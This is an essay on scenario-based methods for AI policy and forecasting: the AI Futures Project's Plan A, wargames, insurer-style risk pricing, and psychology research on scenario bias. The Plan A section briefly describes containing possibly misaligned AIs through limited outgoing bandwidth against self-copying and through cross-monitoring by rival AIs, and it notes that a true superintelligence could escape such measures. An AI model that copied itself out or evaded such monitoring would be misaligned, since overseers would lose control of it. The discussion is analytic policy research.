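A set of scenarios can show that a policy fails in some future, but a proposal may be too vague to test this way. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests checking for vagueness by having the person proposing a policy write a plausible, concrete story in which it makes the world better. After each event, they ask what happens next and whether every government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests.

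Many US proposals aim to reach AGI before China. The writer Gwern asks what the US would then do in the year before China catches up. It could attack Chinese AI projects, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth, and a proposal that doesn't choose among these hasn't explained why winning matters. Retraining schemes have a similar weakness. Retraining helped when machines took over some jobs and created others, but an AI that can do all office work can also do the office jobs people retrain for.

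In *AI 2027*, the threat of legal liability is unlikely to determine what OpenBrain does when it has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may be misaligned, and a Chinese company is two months behind. But the AI Futures Project accepts that liability might work well if the main danger is criminals misusing AI while the courts still function. Supporters and critics of liability can then at least learn from the test that they disagree about the danger rather than the law.

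The project's best evidence for the method comes from a mistake in its own draft. The draft called for the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. Each would need to check that the other was complying, but much of the technology for this didn't exist. The writers went back and added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed what they thought governments should do now.

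If nobody can write a plausible story in which a policy helps, that is a serious warning. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a good writer can make many bad policies succeed on paper. For modest proposals, the project suggests imagining a world where the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that world is and how much the writer had to contrive events to reach it.

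A reader objected to the assumption that governments follow their interests. The reader argued that if Xi Jinping insulted the US president on television, American policy might change a great deal even though American interests had not. A scenario in which everyone behaves sensibly may be a poor test of a policy meant for a crisis.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and calls the course it recommends Plan A. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if Plan A is not followed. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that under the plan the same development might take about a decade instead of a single year.

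Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

- In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
- In the early 2030s companies go on training and selling AI in those data centres, up to a limit on capability that both countries raise together.
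- In 2035 they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, under heavy guard.
- Around 2040, if people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them control over such things as nuclear launches, while elected or appointed leaders keep making ordinary policy. Development towards superintelligence starts again.

The plan doesn't assume that the AIs of 2035 are aligned. Their data centres have so little outgoing bandwidth that an AI would need decades to copy itself out, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor it. Alexander says these precautions wouldn't hold a true superintelligence, which is why the pause comes before one is built.

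Going too slowly is also dangerous, because arms control treaties break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The project estimates that inspectors would find only 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

That last estimate is sensitive to how quickly AI software improves. The missing 1.5% is one sixty-seventh of a country's chips, so after about six doublings of software efficiency, those chips could do as much as the country's whole stock could in 2029. If efficiency doubles every two years, the secret programme reaches that point in 2041, just after the pause ends. If it doubles every year, the programme gets there in 2035, as the pause begins. Matching the computing power of 2029 doesn't necessarily mean having an intelligence explosion, so the project's estimate could still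 be right, but the margin may be small.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) tests such deals formally and finds that a leader that advances more slowly than its follower can through its own research gets overtaken unless it finishes first. For example, if a country with a two-year lead pauses for five years while a rival secretly carries on, it keeps its lead only if the rival moves at less than 40% of its former speed. The paper concludes that cheaper monitoring, a faster response to cheating and verified safety commitments can make cooperation last longer.

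### The other plans

The letters of Plan A's alternatives resemble those in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped write *AI 2040*, ranks the plans by how much political will they need. In Plan A, the world has about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on a leading company's advantage of two to nine months, which is close to Karnofsky's original Magma scenario. In Plan D, a small team inside a mostly uninterested company does what it can.

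Another option, Plan S, is a complete stop. The authors are sympathetic to it, according to one reader's *Executive summary*, and think the choice between A and S may depend on how well one expects a US–China deal and alignment research to go. They mainly worry that no treaty lasts forever. If a ban collapsed after thirty years, the race would resume in whatever conditions then existed, so restarting AI development deliberately while the deal still holds seems better to them. A complete stop would also make any hidden chips more valuable, because nobody else would have many.

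The team behind Plan A doesn't expect governments to choose it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview for 80,000 Hours, report that Kokotajlo gives the plan a 5–20% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. Timewell (2026), a business column, gives the team's range for Plan A's chances as 3–15% and calls Plan D the most likely path, at 25–50%. Campaigning for Plan A could still be worthwhile. If the risk were 50% without the plan and 15% with it, raising the plan's chance from 10% to 20% would lower the overall risk from 46.5% to 43%, provided that reluctant governments carried it out as carefully as willing ones.

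### Objections to Plan A

Alexander openly acknowledges the plan's largest assumption, that America makes only good decisions, while other countries in the story act in their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The project therefore does not give US policies the scrutiny it recommends for everyone else's. Karnofsky made a similar assumption about Magma and IAIA.

A reader of the announcement pointed out that if voters fear AI and politicians consider the companies too powerful, the government could take the companies over, and it has legal powers it might use to do so. The reader doubted that a government which believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands while negotiating with China. The scenario doesn't explore nationalization, though it would change who trains the AIs and whom the inspectors have to deal with.

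The most detailed criticism, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the agreement lacks a way to make decisions. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators approve it, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents shout and threaten until they agree to ban it. Agreements are normally meant to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. The scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and think even their loose arrangement improves on the present.

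The gap matters more because, under the deal, each country can respond to cheating by destroying the other's AI computing power if it accepts the loss of its own. Nuclear deterrence has a similar logic, but radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the alarm about an AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A country might also make this threat for unrelated reasons, especially if its own economy depends less on AI chips.

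China may not want the deal. The critic puts the American lead at around eight months and isn't sure that it will grow, or that China's leaders would consider the gap fatal. China already leads in many areas, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity. The authors conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but pointed out that the United States would then have more.

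The privacy objection is that only about a millionth of computing power would be fully private, in an economy where AI does most of the work. The plan guarantees that nobody stores users' queries on computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It offers a weaker, probabilistic guarantee on the equivalent of 100 million chips, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. The authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private computing. Another commenter thought this missed the difficulty, which is that the governments in charge choose which plan to carry out, and for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a nearly identical one that keeps it with them.

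The plan's openness about research is meant to let outsiders see how companies train their AIs, so they can spot dangerous methods early and notice abuses. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, favours the idea but describes it as very hard to achieve. Openness also conflicts with another part of the plan, because every published discovery reaches the secret programmes too. The scenario makes this point about the Chinese company's discovery.

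### What a game can show

A scenario writer has to decide what every actor does, and can easily make a rival too cooperative. In a tabletop exercise, each role has its own player, who pursues that role's goals. This is why the AI Futures Project values the exercises it ran for *AI 2027*.

Suppose the project had players role-play the Chinese company's discovery from 2031. The company's player wants to sell it and the American regulator wants it banned. Someone then asks who can order the company to stop, and what happens if it refuses. A single run is enough to raise these questions, even if the scenario is unlikely. If no one at the table knows who has that authority, the organisers can find out whether anyone does in real life.

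Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about competition to build advanced AI, first developed in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games run over four years. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to sustain. Races between teams were destabilising, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

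The findings are impressions collected in a structured interview with the game's three senior facilitators, who may remember the dramatic games best. The game is meant both to explore possible futures and to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, and a game designed to raise that awareness will probably contain many catastrophes.

For this reason, we can't treat the share of games that end badly as the probability of a bad outcome in the real world. Suppose 20 out of 25 games end in an arms race. The usual statistical formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 91%, but this describes what would happen if similar people played the same game again. It doesn't account for the possibility that real leaders are more cautious than the players, or that the rules make racing too attractive.

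A single rule can decide the result of a role-played exercise. If the designers give secret cheating a one-in-six chance of discovery each round, a cheater goes undetected for five rounds 40% of the time. If they make the chance one in two, that falls to 3%. Treaties will look hopeless under the first rule and fairly robust under the second, so the players will mostly learn what the designers already believed about inspections.

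Organisers can learn more about causes if they change one thing and keep the rest the same. RAND's Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play terrorists planning a biological attack. Using a large language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) wonder in *Dark Speculation* whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon or another use for the model. The result is also specific to the AI of its time. According to the Government Office for Science, developers had found by 2025 that some systems substantially increased the risk of severe misuse.

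### Putting a price on a story

Carpenter and colleagues want to derive probabilities from scenarios by having insurers assess them. They base the idea on an official request that US insurers received in 2024 under the country's terrorism insurance programme. The request described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. It asked each company to estimate its losses, although nothing of the kind had ever happened there.

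Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI. One group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, a second estimates how likely and how damaging they would be, and decision-makers combine the results before the process starts again. The proposal sorts events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. Each round moves some events out of the last category. Without this process, analysts tend to assume that the worst future disaster will resemble the worst on record.

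The simplest version of the mathematics comes from insurance. If N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

In this model, disasters occur at random at a steady rate, and the expected loss per year is that rate times the average loss. Suppose the insurers expect a $50 billion AI-assisted attack on the power grid once in 50 years. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year, and the chance of at least one attack in a decade is 18%. An analyst who counts only past events would put both figures at zero. Now suppose the writers think of a rarer, $3 trillion disaster that the insurers expect once in 1,000 years. It adds $3 billion a year, so the first calculation omitted three-quarters of the expected loss.

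Carpenter and colleagues want detailed stories that include what caused each event and what might have stopped it. This detail can make people less pessimistic. They could assign almost any probability to a vague fear of an AI-designed plague, but a detailed account shows how many things have to go right for the attacker. Carpenter and colleagues also want the insurers to work independently of the writers, who may overestimate the likelihood of what they have just described.

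In the Atlanta example, insurers estimate what they would lose if the bomb went off, but not how likely that is, which is harder. The scenario is too specific to have a useful probability, so they would need to estimate the chance of any attack similar to it.

The families must not overlap either, or the total would count some disasters twice. This would rule out the British government's five scenarios, which overlap by design. For the rarest disasters, the insurers would have no claims to compare their estimates with, so two competent teams could produce estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, and neither could show the other was wrong.

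## Whether imagining scenarios improves or distorts judgement

Carpenter and colleagues want insurers to estimate a disaster's probability independently of the people who write about it, in case the writers come to believe their own stories. Psychologists have studied this danger since the 1970s and have found it in writers, readers and professional forecasters.

### A cause makes an event seem likelier

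In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group gave an estimate more than three times as high.

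| Event in 1983 | Who judged it | Event alone | Event with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (Soviet invasion of Poland) |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (dramatic rise in oil prices) |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake in California) |

The figures, published in 1983, are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil effect was smaller because anyone asked about a large fall in consumption will think of a price rise unprompted.

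Perhaps the forecasters asked only about diplomatic relations hadn't thought of Poland, and the longer question reminded the others of a real danger. The higher estimate might then be the better one, and the people who gave the lower one would have erred through lack of imagination. This experiment can't rule that out, because nobody answered both questions. But a reminder can't explain why, when 115 students saw two statements side by side, 58 per cent thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack.

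A scenario can correct an estimate by mentioning an overlooked cause, or inflate it by making a familiar cause vivid. We can't tell which has happened from the new estimate alone. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

They also worried about plans, because people tend to overrate a plan's chance of success compared with an equally probable failure. Success through a series of likely steps makes a good story, but the plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. A reader of a story in which Magma's precautions all work may therefore come away too confident, even if every step in it is reasonable.

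### Imagining an outcome, and explaining it

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election, before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the other students did. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when people explained a hypothetical event, and had assumed that the explanation caused the effect. Carroll asked some students to also explain the result they imagined, and this made no difference. He concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easier to picture.

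Carter won, so the students who imagined his victory ended up with the better forecasts. But the exercise gave them no extra information about the election, and it would have made their forecasts worse if Ford had won.

In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record didn't differ. One null result is weak evidence, but it may mean that people are harder to sway when they must predict a specific count.

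Imagining a scenario can also change behaviour. W. Larry Gregory and colleagues found in 1982 that homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

In his review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler argues that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true makes them more confident in it. In his account, people explain or imagine something by temporarily assuming that it is true and asking how well it fits what they know. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they look for, in ways that favour the hypothesis over the alternatives. Some of the added confidence remains after they drop the assumption.

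A nearcaster may spend months supposing that transformative AI will arrive soon and working out what would follow. The supposition needn't be likely, but the work could make the nearcaster think it is. An inflated probability would then lead a funder to spend too much on preparing for that case. Psychologists have also found that imagining an event repeatedly can strengthen the effect, so repeating the exercise, which Karnofsky hopes will help people learn, could inflate their estimates further. The effect might also explain why some of the superforecasters who built conditional trees raised their estimates of extinction risk so much, although news about AI could also have raised them.

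### Tetlock's experts and the breakup of Canada

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for almost 20 years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts usually gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they did barely better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance.

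Tetlock called experts hedgehogs if they applied one big idea to everything, and foxes if they combined many smaller ideas and doubted grand theories. Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs, meaning that events they called 10% likely happened closer to 10% of the time. They were also better at giving high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

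Scenario consultants say that their method opens people's minds, so Tetlock tested it on his experts. One exercise covered the possible breakup of Canada, and another covered the future of the Japanese economy. In the Canadian exercise, experts gave probabilities to many branches that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness, rather than judging only whether Quebec would secede.

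Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for Canada added up to 1.0, as they should. Afterwards they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) notes that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. They knew enough to make every scenario seem plausible and were open-minded enough to take each one seriously, whereas the hedgehogs dismissed the odd ones.

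Tetlock's explanation is that as the images become vivid, it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Someone considering the branch in which Alberta leaves Canada to join the United States looks for reasons it might happen and finds some, but the task gives no guidance on which other branch's probability to lower in return. Tversky and Koehler had already developed a similar theory in 1994, in which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A description that lists more ways for something to happen therefore gets a higher probability.

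Probabilities that add up to more than one are plainly wrong, so Tetlock had the experts adjust them until the total was one. This didn't restore their original beliefs. Suppose a fox starts with a 30% chance that Canada breaks up and a 70% chance that it holds together. After the exercise, the branches in which it breaks up total 90% and the others 68%, which makes 158%. The simplest adjustment divides each figure by the total:

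0.90 / 1.58 = 57% and 0.68 / 1.58 = 43%.

The fox now thinks Canada will probably break up, because the exercise included more ways for it to break up than to stay together. Canada stayed together, so the fox's squared error rises from 0.3² = 0.09 to 0.57² = 0.32. In the real exercise, branching followed by adjustment reduced the foxes' accuracy to the level of the hedgehogs'.

The loss of accuracy depends partly on how events turned out. Caplan points out that the exercise made people raise their probabilities for events that didn't occur, but Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty in 1995. If it had left, the same foxes might have looked far-sighted. A total probability of 158% would be wrong whatever happened in Canada, so the evidence that branching makes people incoherent is stronger than the evidence that it makes them inaccurate.

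### Wider ranges are not always better

The best argument for using scenarios is that they can counter overconfidence. People asked for a range that should contain the right answer 80% of the time usually give one that is too narrow. In 1993, Schoemaker reported two experiments on how scenarios affect such ranges and two on whether people's beliefs are consistent with each other. He argued that scenarios help by using one bias to offset another. Detailed stories about extreme futures seem more likely than they are, which can widen a range that was too narrow.

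Two opposite errors cancel only if they are about the same size, and we can't judge that from the width of a range. One standard scoring rule gives an 80% range a penalty equal to its width plus ten times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. Suppose a forecaster expects an AI to score between 40 and 60 on some test. The penalty is 20 if the result falls inside the range and 70 if the result is 65. If the forecaster reads some scenarios and widens the range to between 30 and 70, the penalty is 40 in both cases.

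If every miss is like this one, and the original range misses a fraction m of the time, the original range's average penalty is 20 + 50m. The widened range's penalty is 40, so widening helps only if m is above 40%. For a forecaster whose 80% range really did miss 20% of the time, the scenarios raise the average penalty from 30 to 40. Schoemaker's method should therefore help people who are badly overconfident and harm people who are well calibrated, much as Tetlock's exercise harmed the foxes.

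Paul Goodwin and colleagues tested how scenarios affect accuracy by asking participants to forecast demand for a product and decide how much of it to make. Some saw only past demand, while others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario. Those who read the scenarios made less accurate forecasts, and their production decisions were further from optimal.

If the latest demand was above average, participants concentrated on the optimistic scenario and discounted the pessimistic one. If it was below average, they did the reverse, so the two opposite scenarios did not balance each other. Something similar could easily happen to someone who reads one fast and one slow AI scenario in a month of startling AI news. They might trust the fast one more than they would have trusted the news alone.

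### Real investment decisions

Most of this evidence comes from students or from experiments with little at stake. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran three experiments with people who worked in the field. They say earlier experiments had found that using multiple scenarios changed people's confidence in their judgement, but in their own experiments they found no overall increase or decrease in confidence.

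The experts were judging investments in transport infrastructure, which can take years to build and decades to wear out. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) reports that the participating companies and agencies planned to use the results. Two to six days before a workshop, each participant said whether to invest in various elements of the network. They hadn't yet seen the four scenarios, so the researchers had a record of their earlier views.

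Experts became more favourable to an investment if it was useful in a scenario they worked with, and less favourable if it wasn't. This is sensible if they hadn't considered that future before, but it also gives whoever writes the scenarios a lot of influence. If a port expansion is useful in three of the four scenarios, experts will probably become more favourable to it, even if the fourth scenario is more likely than the other three combined. A government that uses five AI scenarios without assigning them probabilities faces the same problem.

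Phadnis and colleagues measured whether experts changed their minds about investments, not whether they chose better ones. We might have to wait decades to learn that, and by then many other things would have affected the results.

Scenarios may have benefits that probability estimates don't capture. Herman Kahn said they could provide "ersatz experience" of situations with no clear precedent, according to Axios's *A new science of prediction* (2020). A team that has rehearsed a crisis may respond faster, even if it thought the crisis unlikely. But imagining a disaster doesn't ensure that people prepare for it. The United States was badly prepared for Covid-19, despite several outbreaks of new diseases in the previous 20 years and many reports and war games that had warned of a pandemic.

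### Did past futurists get things right?

Karnofsky questioned whether people are really so bad at thinking about the distant future, citing his essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), which he had published two months before he proposed nearcasting. The essay relied on work by Arb Research, which collected predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made about the real world. The researchers graded each prediction as right, wrong or somewhere in between, and rated its difficulty.

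Karnofsky thought Asimov and Clarke had predicted the future reasonably well and Heinlein much worse. He considered the record too inconclusive to settle whether careful people could do better, and he didn't claim it showed that futurists were reliable.

Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, thought Karnofsky's reading was much too kind. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), he counted how many of well-known futurists' predictions had come true, excluding those too vague to grade. Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions were right, but Luu put the figure at 7%. Other famous futurists also did very badly. Luu blamed their methods, especially applying one favourite idea to every field without learning much about any of them.

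Two honest graders can differ this much partly because predictions are vague. Suppose a futurist made 100 predictions, of which 20 were clearly right, 20 clearly wrong and 60 arguable. The futurist's accuracy is 50% if we leave out the arguable cases, 20% if we count them as failures and 80% if we count them as successes. The choice also affects how we compare futurists, because vague predictions make it easier to avoid clear mistakes.

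The difficulty of the predictions matters just as much. Being right half the time is remarkable if informed people at the time would have given each prediction a 10% chance, but poor if they would have given it 80%. Arb Research's difficulty ratings help, but its graders already knew the outcomes, and a prediction that came true can look easier in hindsight than it was. A better comparison would use probabilities that other people wrote down when the predictions were made.

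Luu's sample also included people who weren't professional futurists. Caplan, who tends to bet against dramatic change, had the best record and had won every public bet that had been settled. Expecting little change is a good rule in most fields, but it has worked badly for AI, and in 2023 Caplan admitted that he would probably lose a bet that no AI would get As on his economics exams by 2029.

The dispute between Karnofsky and Luu provides only limited evidence about nearcasting. Nearcasters try to say what should be done in a specified situation, which Asimov and Kurzweil mostly did not do. We also don't know how well the same futurists would have predicted if they hadn't imagined the future in detail, so Luu's results don't show that writing scenarios made their predictions worse, though they are a good reason to distrust confident people with one big idea.

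### Panels that gave numbers

An alternative to imagining scenarios is to ask a panel for probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a long tournament in which superforecasters and experts on various risks gave numerical forecasts, discussed them and revised them. In 2025 it checked the forecasts on questions that had been settled.

The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI performing at gold-medal level in the Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. AI systems from two companies reached that level in July 2025.

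Four surprises about AI in the same three years are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because anyone who expected slow progress would have missed them all. But the institute has since found similar signs in another panel. In a 2026 report on expert and superforecaster views on the future of AI research, it said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

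Panels don't always underestimate progress. Respondents to the survey on AI in 2025 overestimated progress on programming problems but underestimated AI companies' revenue. *AI 2027* also expected most things to happen sooner than they did. We can't tell whether the method or the prior belief produced these errors, because people chose their own method, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion is much more likely to write a scenario about one. The evidence therefore doesn't show that scenarios make people predict events too early or numerical forecasts too late, and it doesn't support averaging the two.

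The institute also found that people who answered these near-term questions more accurately were not noticeably more or less worried about existential risk than the others. Accurate forecasts over three years may be poor evidence of good judgement about an unprecedented transition.

### Scenarios with questions attached

J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock argue that planners shouldn't have to choose between scenarios and forecasts. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), they propose that planners write several contrasting scenarios, then work backwards from each to identify what would have to happen first. Planners turn these events into clusters of precise questions that will be settled fairly soon. Forecasters give probabilities for the questions, update them as news arrives and are scored for accuracy. Their forecasts show which scenario the world is moving towards.

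A simple calculation shows how this could work before any question is settled. Suppose planners have a fast scenario and a slow one, and consider no other futures. They ask whether an AI will complete a certain month-long programming project by the end of next year, and judge this 70% likely in the fast scenario and 40% likely in the slow one. If the crowd of forecasters says 60%, the weight w it implicitly gives the fast scenario satisfies

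0.7w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.6,

so w is two-thirds. If the crowd later moves to 55%, w falls to a half. If it moves to 80%, w would have to be above one, which is impossible. The planners have then misjudged one of the conditional probabilities, or the world is moving towards a future they didn't write about. A set of scenarios without questions would give no such warning.

The example also shows that relying on one question can easily mislead, because a change of five percentage points in the crowd's forecast moved the weight by almost 17. A cluster of questions is safer, provided they don't all depend on the same thing.

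In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology broke broad scenarios about technology and security into measurable trends, which a crowd forecast on Foretell, the centre's public forecasting site. The project showed that people can do this work, but it didn't test whether officials who see the forecasts make better decisions. McCaslin and colleagues came closer to testing one part of the approach when they found that questions drawn from expert interviews were more informative than popular ones, though the first of those questions won't be settled until 2030. A proper test would randomly assign planners to receive only scenarios, only forecasts or both, and compare their later judgements with events.

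### Safeguards with evidence behind them

An easy precaution is to write down a probability before reading or writing a scenario, as the experts did for Phadnis and colleagues. If the estimate then rises, the forecaster can ask which new fact justifies the increase. If the only change is a more vivid picture, the forecaster should return to the earlier number. But because of the anchoring that Brookings warns about, the earlier number should serve as a check on the later one and shouldn't automatically replace it.

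Imagining a different outcome also helps. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explained a second plausible outcome were less biased towards the first one they had explained, even when the second wasn't its opposite. Explaining an implausible alternative didn't help. Someone who writes a story in which AI research accelerates in 2027 should therefore write another, with equal care, in which it stalls for believable reasons. Goodwin's experiment suggests that just giving readers two opposite scenarios isn't enough, since they can ignore the one they find less convincing.

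The wording of a question makes a large difference to people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, and 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. When the questions asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. This fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

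The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer claims that many such biases disappear when questions are asked about frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In this experiment the error shrank a great deal but did not disappear. There is only one future, so a forecaster would have to ask something like "in how many of 100 worlds like ours does this happen?", which is less natural than counting men. It still seems worth asking this question and making a separate estimate for each part of the story.

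People who split the future into many scenarios should check that the probabilities add up to one, but Tetlock's results for foxes show that this isn't enough. They should also keep the estimate they gave before splitting and explain any difference. There is better evidence for averaging several people's estimates. In Tetlock's data, the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, and the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly cancelled out. Averaging won't correct an error that everyone shares, such as the panels' low expectations of AI.

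Training improves forecasts a little. In forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored, Welton Chang and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants a lesson of about an hour on topics such as base rates and averaging. Over the following year, their forecasts were roughly 6–11% more accurate than those of untrained participants. The tournament questions mostly concerned events less than a year away, so the lesson may help less with forecasts about the 2030s.

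Separating writers from estimators, as Carpenter and colleagues suggest, protects the estimators only if they don't read the full story. The forecasters in Istanbul hadn't written anything, yet half a sentence about Poland influenced them. An organiser could give some estimators only the final event and others the event with its supposed cause, as Tversky and Kahneman did. If the estimators who see the cause give higher numbers, the organiser should ask those who saw only the event whether they had considered that cause. If they hadn't, the scenario probably added information they lacked. If they had, the difference roughly measures how much the story is inflating the estimate.
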